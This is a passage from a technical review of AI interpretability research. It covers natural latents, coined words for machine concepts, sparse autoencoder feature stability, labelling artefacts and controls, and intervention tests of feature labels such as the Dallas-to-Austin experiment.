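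Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions that rule out this kind of mismatch. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable Λ, which may differ between them. Both variables must satisfy a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

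This means that for someone who knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work it out from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. We can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the exact state of a distant one.

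The theorem states that Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her variable from any mediating variable Bob uses if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction holds because all the information shared by the two parts, X₁ and X₂, must pass through Bob's variable. Alice can compute her variable from either part alone, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's variable must contain it. For the "only if" direction, Bob can use X₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

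Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when we know Bob's is at most

ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

where the two terms measure, in bits, how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation and Alice's falls short of redundancy. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often. The second batch usually gives the same answer as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Because the flips are independent once we know the bias, the mediation error is zero. A model that tracks the bias therefore determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess.

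If Bob's concepts represent human ones, the theorem explains why a network and people might share concepts such as temperature. It does not guarantee that a single word will match Alice's variable, because computing that variable may require combining several of Bob's concepts. For some pairs of parts, no natural latent exists. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts. A grandmaster and AlphaZero can disagree about which side a position favours, and the theorem does not cover concepts that explain such disagreements.

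### Teaching a model new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to share a concept. If researchers call a neuron's concept "sentiment", they may think it matches the human one, whereas a new word would remind them to check. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't expect larger models to close the gap, because machines that surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack.

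In one experiment, they trained a new word to represent what the language model Gemma considers a good response, using responses that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for an "extremely" good response in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not" good one. When they asked for an "extremely not" good response to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which fits its tendency to give refusals its lowest scores.

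Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained it on requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer", paired with responses that showed the intended concept. Training changed only the new token's embedding, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent. They trained each of seven new words on 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions, and tested it on 100 other questions.

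They then asked Gemma what each word meant. In one version, Gemma listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve questions, and a stronger model condensed the answers into a description. The researchers checked these explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each version reproduced. Figures above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the examples.

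| Intended concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
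| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Single existing words were poor substitutes for the new words, but long descriptions came close. Most of the difference between their averages comes from one row, the habit of using "like". Without that row, descriptions average 92% and new words 90%.

Some explanations worked on the model for reasons a person would not guess. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The description for wrong answers could also mislead people. It calls for random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings, so a reader would expect gibberish more than an ordinary mistake. These tests show whether an explanation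 controls a model, but not whether people would understand it correctly.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught people machine concepts without naming them. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared activations along the continuation that it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

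v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t. Here, z⁺ is the activation along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation along a worse one. The vector represents something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves in the relevant positions, trained it on example positions, and checked whether the concept helped it on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept counted as new if its vector was easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from those on human games. This test removed 27.1% of the rest. Novelty in this sense is only indirect evidence that no person has the concept.

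Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one successful lesson, White's bishop provokes a small weakness in Black's pawns and then retreats. The weakness later allows White to sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. A grandmaster who had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four puzzles for this concept found two in the next four. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports a failed lesson about valuing space over material. A grandmaster solved one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's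 move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

The overall improvement is encouraging, but it comes from only four people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may also have taught them to look for surprising moves in general, but players at this level do so routinely. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help show whether the improvement came from learning the concepts or from looking for surprising moves.

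Much of AlphaZero's knowledge corresponds to human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many of these concepts from the model's activations, although it had never trained on human games.

### Whether a long description is enough

The opposing view is that ordinary language already has all the words we need. People often express new ideas by combining familiar words, and natural language autoencoders already describe activations in free text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it could be too long to use, just as conversation would suffer if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. Part of the dispute is therefore about convenience. Even if a paragraph is enough to understand a feature once, a name would help someone who refers to it every day.

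Gemma can use a new word because training has given the word a meaningful embedding, but a person needs examples or a description to understand it. The Arabic script feature already had a unique name, "A/1/3450", but nobody could tell from that name what the feature responded to.

The neologism experiments provide little evidence about whether some concepts cannot be described in existing language. The researchers produced the training examples for all seven concepts in the table by giving a stronger model English instructions, so each concept had a short English description from the start. The poor result for "like" shows that Gemma described its new word inadequately, since "use the word 'like' often" describes the habit well.

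Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response, a concept closer to a machine's own. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. This suggests that the concept is hard to convey with a few examples, but the researchers did not compare the new word with a careful description.

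The chess study also did not test whether a written explanation would have taught a concept as well as the examples the grandmasters learned from. The grandmasters could explain many of the individual moves in ordinary chess language, but Schut and colleagues had difficulty stating what the positions for one concept had in common.

A direct test for gaps in human vocabulary would use concepts found inside a model rather than ones defined in English. One group of people would study examples of each concept, another would read descriptions of increasing length, and both would then predict the model's behaviour in new cases. If long descriptions worked as well as examples, ordinary language would be enough for those concepts, and new words would only save time. The case for a gap would be much stronger if the readers' accuracy levelled off well below the other group's, even with descriptions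 from several skilled writers.

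## Labels that come from the labelling method

Before deciding whether people have a word for a feature, a researcher needs to know whether the feature and its label reflect the model. Every method of naming features involves choices, such as which SAE to train and which texts to show the labeller, and these choices can produce a label that sounds right but doesn't reflect the model. A labelling artefact is a label that comes from the labeller, vocabulary, probe set, dictionary or score rather than from the model under study.

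### The counterfactual test

A researcher can detect labelling artefacts by changing the method used on the same model, for example by training a new SAE or using different photographs. Another test is to apply the original method to an altered model, such as one with random weights. A label that reflects something the model has learned should survive reasonable changes to the method and disappear when the model no longer has the feature.

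| When the method changes | When the model changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays | The label disappears | The label reflects the model |
| The label changes | The label stays | The label is an artefact |
| The label changes | The label disappears | Both contribute, and other labels may fit the model equally well |
| The label stays | The label stays | Both models have the feature, or the inputs alone produce the label |

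Changing the labelling method is more informative when it replaces one reasonable choice with another, such as a different random seed. Swapping "bridge" and "tree" in all of CLIP's training captions would swap those labels in CLIP-Dissect, but this would only show that the method needs correct captions. A test that changes the labelled model must use a new model that lacks the feature in question. Two models trained on web pages may both have a feature for Arabic script, so getting that label from both wouldn't suggest that it came from the method. Differences in wording don't count as changes if the labels apply to the same inputs, as "rabbit" and "bunny" do.

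### The dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. This is a linear assignment problem because features from the same layer can be compared directly.

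Each feature has a dictionary entry and an encoder vector, the list of numbers the SAE uses to calculate the feature's activity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by either list gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of features met this standard. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% did. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the others.

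The overlap was higher for SAEs that penalise total activity than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each input. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and longer training increased it. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared in smaller dictionaries for GPT-2.

Features that appear with only one seed can still have labels that score well. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to use each label to predict which of 200 texts activated the feature. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, labels scored higher when their features appeared with more seeds.

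The Supreme Court label may be accurate, because it predicts well when that feature is active. But it is doubtful to conclude from this that the model itself has a separate component for such abbreviations. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. The choice of division also has practical effects. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same change to a concept can alter the activations differently when the concept comes from a different seed.

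Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one SAE, they counted the number X of other SAEs that had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and estimated the probability of reappearance as

p = X / 95

The average was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and it did not compare encoder vectors. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

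Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, with p of at least 0.95, damaged the model's next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones, with p of at most 0.05. To make the comparison fair, they removed four times as many unstable features, because these are active less often.

Stable and unstable features also received different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

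Although individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, those of different SAEs covered much the same subspace (the set of directions that can be made by combining them), so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. A name for a single unstable feature depends on the seed, as a name for one axis depends on the surveyor. It may therefore be better to name the whole group of features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) likewise found nearly the same results with three different seeds when it used SAEs to measure overall properties of a model's activations instead of interpreting individual features.

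The control is to train several SAEs, though not necessarily 96, and report p with each label. With five additional SAEs trained from independent seeds, a feature with p of 0.95 would have a 99.9% chance of reappearing in at least three of them, while a feature with p of 0.05 would have about a 0.1% chance.

### Assumptions in the design of an SAE

New seeds cannot reveal a bias that all SAEs of the same design share. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, two common designs, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation exceeds a threshold, so the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

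Suppose a model represents "first", "second" and "third" by activations that point in the same direction but have lengths of 1, 2 and 3. A single feature that is active on one side of a flat boundary cannot be active on "second" alone, because any side that contains "second" also contains "first" or "third". Retraining with different random seeds would not change this. Researchers have found concepts in real networks that depend on the length of an activation in a similar way.

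A TopK SAE keeps only the most active features for each input. Because it selects features by comparing them with each other, it can separate concepts that differ in angle even where a flat boundary could not. But it keeps the same number of features for every input, which, according to Hindupur and colleagues, suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. In real models, some concepts lie along a single line and others need more dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues built another SAE, SpaDE, to handle both concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate and concepts that differ in dimension, and report that it found concepts the other designs missed.

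Data with known features provide a more direct check. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from a dictionary of 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the true features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

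In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B in the same study used only one for every 7 to 29 dimensions. The artificial test may therefore exaggerate how many features real SAEs miss. TopK's success in the simpler version does show that the features could be found, and that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found them.

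### Labels from an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several untrained versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third version used the original weights from before training began.

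For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, a separate language model, wrote a description of each feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability that it would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

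For the largest model, the scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped at many layers. Scores were close to 0.5 only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. The smaller trained models scored higher than their untrained versions. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

An untrained network can have features that are easy to describe because it still receives structured input. Let z be a list of underlying features, only a few of which are active at a time, and suppose that they combine to form an input x = Dz. A layer with random weights W then computes

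Wx = (WD)z

The output is still a combination of the same few features, with WD in place of D, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these can make the output sparser than the input. They did not determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

They expected the trained models to have more abstract features, and measured this by how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

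H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "span" has an H of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to 16 tokens has an H of 4 bits. H rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the untrained models and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

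Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and they recommend routine comparison with untrained models. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

Replies to the study mostly accepted its results but disputed their importance. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest kind for a language model to describe. The participant noted that all three sample features given for random models in the study's appendix were single-token features, and quoted Bricken and colleagues, who had checked a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features, such as one for "file", but could not make much sense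 of the rest.

This explanation fits Heap and colleagues' measurements of H. The label "active on the token 'file'" is true of a feature in an untrained network, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything. A label such as "Arabic script" is different, because nothing would lead a network whose embeddings are also random to group different Arabic words together. Results from untrained models therefore cast more doubt on average scores than on labels that cover many unrelated-looking tokens.

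A stricter test can separate trained from untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the numbers that make up an activation, without an SAE, and repeated the search on untrained copies of three language models. None of 175 candidate features reached the study's threshold in the untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in the untrained Mistral 7B. A separate search without predefined concepts found only one feature in the untrained models, which was active on words with no obvious connection, such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

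### The labeller's own knowledge

A labeller can produce a true description using information that did not come from the model. Suppose a verbaliser receives an activation from the sentence "She took the lift to the top of the Eiffel Tower" and has to name the country. If the activation encodes only that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, the verbaliser can still answer "France" from its own training. The answer would be correct even if the target model had never learned where the tower is.

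*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether tests of verbalisers can rule out descriptions that come from the labelling method. It compares answers based on a model's activations with answers based on the original input alone. For some tasks used in earlier research, descriptions of the activations appeared to add nothing to what a language model could learn from the input. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything about the target model's knowledge or processing.

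"Privileged information" means information about the model that the input does not provide. A model computes its activation from the input, so someone with the input and all the model's weights could recover everything in the activation. But the input alone does not show how this model differs from others that might be given the same text, so a useful test question must have an answer that depends on the model.

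Comparing several versions of the labeller would help separate the possible sources of a correct answer.

| What the labeller receives | What a correct answer could come from |
|---|---|
| The question alone | General knowledge or a lucky guess |
| The question and the input text | The text combined with general knowledge |
| The question and the target model's activation | Any of these, or the target model's own knowledge |
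| The question and another model's activation for the same text | The text, general knowledge or something both models know |

The Eiffel Tower question would probably have the same answer in every row. A researcher could ask a better question by teaching one copy of a model that an invented village is in Norway and another copy that it is in Peru. Both copies would then read the same sentence about the village, with no country mentioned. If a verbaliser that knew nothing about the village named Norway for one copy's activation and Peru for the other's, the difference could only have come from the models.

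The 2025 study also trained a verbaliser based on the language model Ministral to read activations from Llama 3. Because the two models were trained differently, this setup can test whether the verbaliser can report information that only Llama 3 has. The study concluded that this approach needs more work.

Prior knowledge also affects labellers that describe features from examples. A language model trained on many interpretability papers may favour labels such as "legal citations" or "computer code", and the warm start of a natural language autoencoder gives its verbaliser a similar bias. One control is to shuffle the example texts so that each set mixes examples from many features. If the labeller still writes specific, confident descriptions, its confidence is not evidence that a feature has a consistent meaning.

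*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a related control for groups of features in its steering tests. It compares features that share a label with randomly chosen features, matched for number, layer and eligibility for the test. If the random group gave the same results, the label would not explain them. The control is partly a response to Heap and colleagues.

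### Agreement between labellers

Agreement with a second labeller is weak evidence against such errors if both labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every feature has two plausible labels, only one of which is right, and each labeller chooses correctly 70% of the time. Sometimes the second labeller repeats the first one's choice because they share the same biases, and otherwise it chooses independently.

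| How often the second labeller repeats the first | Features on which they agree | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84% |
| Half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

As the labellers become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement means less. In the last row, the second labeller adds nothing.

Language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, Hewitt and colleagues describe a machine-only synonym, "lack", that shortened the answers of both Gemma and Gemini. If Gemma wrote that label for a feature and Gemini checked it, the label could pass even though no person would understand it.

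The same model often both writes and tests a label. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues used separate copies of GPT-4o-mini. This is convenient for testing thousands of labels, but it cannot detect an interpretation that both copies share.

Agreement between two judgements supports a label more strongly when they rest on different kinds of evidence. Bricken and colleagues tested their Arabic script label against a score computed from the characters, which does not depend on how a language model describes text. Where no such score is available, researchers could measure how often two labellers agree on controls, such as features from an untrained model or mixed-up examples. If they agreed on 60% of the real features and 55% of the controls, most of their agreement would come from something other than what the model had learned.

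### The probe set and the word list

A label can also depend on the choice of inputs. For example, removing pictures of snow without wolves changed the best label for a feature from "wolf" to "snow". In Oikarinen and Weng's tests, changing the probe images roughly halved the share of CLIP-Dissect's names that were exact.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) provides a newer example with text. The study used small Gemma models, each trained to have a particular quirk. One family of quirks concerned Italian food and another military submarines. Among other tests, the researchers looked for active SAE features with labels relevant to the quirk.

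On prompts related to the quirk's trigger, even the original Gemma model, which did not have the quirk, scored above the study's background level, probably because text about food activates food features in any model that has them. Someone who tested only the modified model could have taken the resulting labels as evidence of the quirk.

The researchers' main SAE measure avoided this problem by using 50 general prompts and comparing each modified model with the one it came from. They caution that their conclusions apply only to a single SAE with 16,000 features, labels from Neuronpedia and models with about 1 billion parameters.

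The word list causes a similar problem, because a long list contains words that fit a feature by chance. Suppose a feature is active at random on 100 images, and a method picks the word whose scores correlate most strongly with that activity. If the words' scores were independent of one another, the highest correlation would average about 0.15 for a list of 10 words and nearly 0.4 for a list of 20,000. With 1,000 images, the average for 20,000 words would drop to about 0.13. Real words overlap in meaning, so the figures for long lists would be somewhat lower, but the method would still return a word for a meaningless feature.

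A researcher can find the chance level for a real list by shuffling the feature's activity among the images, searching the whole list again for the best-scoring label, and repeating this many times. A label deserves attention only if its score is higher than nearly all the best scores from the shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues' correction for comparing models works the same way.

Shuffling does not show whether the vocabulary lacks the right word. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from their vocabulary, "prague" and "lisbon" replaced it, and both cities are related closely enough to the pictures to score above chance. Removing the best-matching word and searching again is a useful check. If the next word fits almost as well but means something quite different, neither label is reliable.

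### The score

Even with a good probe set, a label can score well and still have serious faults. Korznikov and colleagues used a common test in which a language model read a description and judged 100 texts: 50 that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Because the inactive texts are random, a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a rabbit feature, can get a high score. If 5% of the inactive texts mention some other animal, that label would score 97.5%. But if the feature is active on one passage in a thousand in ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages that mention an animal would activate it.

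The label's score of 97.5% is high because half the test texts activate the feature, compared with one in a thousand in ordinary use. A perfect label would score only 2.5 percentage points higher, but in ordinary use it would be right fifty times as often when it applies.

Researchers can check a score by deliberately making labels worse. They could replace "rabbit" in turn with the broader "animal", the narrower "white rabbit" and a label from an unrelated feature. A score suitable for choosing between labels should fall clearly each time. Denamganaï ran a similar test on natural language autoencoders and found that falsifying claims in their descriptions hardly changed the reconstruction error.

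Another check is to compare the score with human judgement, as Dhimoila and colleagues did for their measure of whether features match across models. They compared features with high alignment scores to features with low ones, and both groups scored well on extraction. The odds that people would recognise a feature's counterpart were 1.5 times as high in the high-alignment group. The measure therefore captures something people can see, but the difference is modest and leaves much of their judgement unexplained.

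Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of restriction:

- A frozen decoder had random dictionary entries that never changed, while the SAE learned when to activate them.
- A frozen encoder had random encoder vectors, while the SAE learned the activation thresholds and the dictionary entries.
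- A soft-frozen decoder started with random entries and could change them, but each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

On Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of features scored 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. Another test measured classification accuracy using the single feature that best indicated each of several concepts, such as a text's topic or programming language. Accuracy was 0.70 for both the ordinary SAE and the one with a frozen decoder, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some are likely to be related to any given concept.

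In the soft-frozen version, an entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting value can still turn far enough to have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. The entries could therefore learn a considerable amount, so this version's success is weaker evidence against the scores than success with fixed entries would be.

The fully frozen versions did worse on some measures. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance in activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Training affects these scores, but a good score alone doesn't show how much the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that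 new designs should clearly outperform all three restricted versions.

A random dictionary can also test conclusions that do not depend on labels. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used graphs of a model's SAE features to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The difference was 15.9 standard deviations from what run-to-run variation would produce, and 16.9 with a dictionary of random directions and a slightly different similarity measure. The study therefore treats the detection as evidence about the model's activations but not about trained SAE features. It needed the trained SAE only to name the features that changed most, and a random dictionary cannot show whether those names are right.

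## What a feature responds to and what it does

Even a label that reflects the model may describe only part of a feature's role. An input-based label describes which inputs activate the feature, and an output-based label describes how the feature changes the model's output. A word can be accurate as an input-based label but wrong as an output-based one.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from a Gemma 2 language model. One SAE feature is strongly active on the word "primary", so "primary" is a good input-based label. The researchers amplified this feature while the model continued "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher. At high strength, it mostly repeated the word "school". The feature seems to indicate that the previous word was "primary", after which the model predicts "school". Amplifying it would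 therefore be a poor way to make the model write about primary colours. Similarly, amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

Some features need both kinds of label. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Both descriptions are correct, but only the two together suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

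### The intervention test

Researchers test an output-based label by intervening on the feature, because more examples of active inputs show only when the feature is active and cannot establish what it does. They use the label to predict how altering the feature should change the output, then alter it during a run with the same input and compare the new output with the prediction. A good test also includes an equally large change to an unrelated feature, since almost any large change will affect the output somehow.

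There are several ways to alter a feature. Researchers can switch it off, replace its activity with the value from another input, or amplify it. Arad and colleagues amplify feature i by changing its activity a(i) to

a(i) + s × a(max)

where a(max) is the activity of the most active feature on that input and s sets the strength. If s is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text breaks down, as it did with "school".

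A feature can affect the output without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Switching off a feature that responded to one name weakened the model's preference for that name. But with fifteen such features switched off at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts, presumably because it also stores the name elsewhere. Features that responded more selectively to a name tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). This is a small sample from an old model, but it shows why a feature's label is not proved wrong when switching the feature off fails to break the behaviour.

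### Replacing Texas with California

The Dallas experiment mentioned earlier, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known intervention test of feature labels. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

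To look for an intermediate step, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activated it, and grouped features with related meanings. One path ran from a "Dallas" group to a "Texas" group and on to a group that promotes the answer "Austin". Another ran from a "capital" group to a group that promotes naming a capital. The researchers finalized the labels and groups before changing the model.

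They then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but had little effect on the group that promotes naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The two groups therefore contributed separately to the answer, as expected from their labels.

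For the replacement test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which activated a "California" group of features. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the labels. They also tried replacements that were not US states, some of which needed a stronger change to alter the answer.

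The features in this experiment belong to a substitute model rather than to Haiku itself. The substitute contains a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few features at a time, but it learns to reproduce what some of the model's layers compute instead of rebuilding an activation. The substitute also copies Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and adds correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Researchers cannot interpret these corrections.

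A substitute can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small artificial network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results, and common training penalties encouraged this. This error would tend to hide an intermediate step such as Texas, so it is a poor explanation for why such a step appears in a diagram. But because steps can be hidden this way, a step's absence from the diagram is weak evidence that the model skips it.

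As Šekrst and Geld point out, Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", so the test is partly independent of the substitute. The effects on other features are less independent. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure guarantees some of them, so they treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also found a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. They report that their diagrams give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the Dallas example was chosen from these successes.

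### How well neuron labels predict effects

Automated labels have done much worse in such tests. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, starting with a random sample of 300 that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that matched its explanation, and the explanation matched only 50% of the phrases on which the neuron was active.

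OpenAI's score could miss these errors because it used only ten passages for each neuron, and the five chosen at random would rarely expose a label that was too broad.

The study then tested whether the explanations predicted the neurons' effects on the model's output. For a neuron labelled "years", the model could complete "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activity replaced by its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the activity of whole groups of neurons.

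On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Only the explanations about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen for responding selectively to the relevant words did far better, so the layers contained usable information about the concepts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this selectivity measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task tested, which is one reason later work moved from neurons to SAE features.

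### Describing features by their effects

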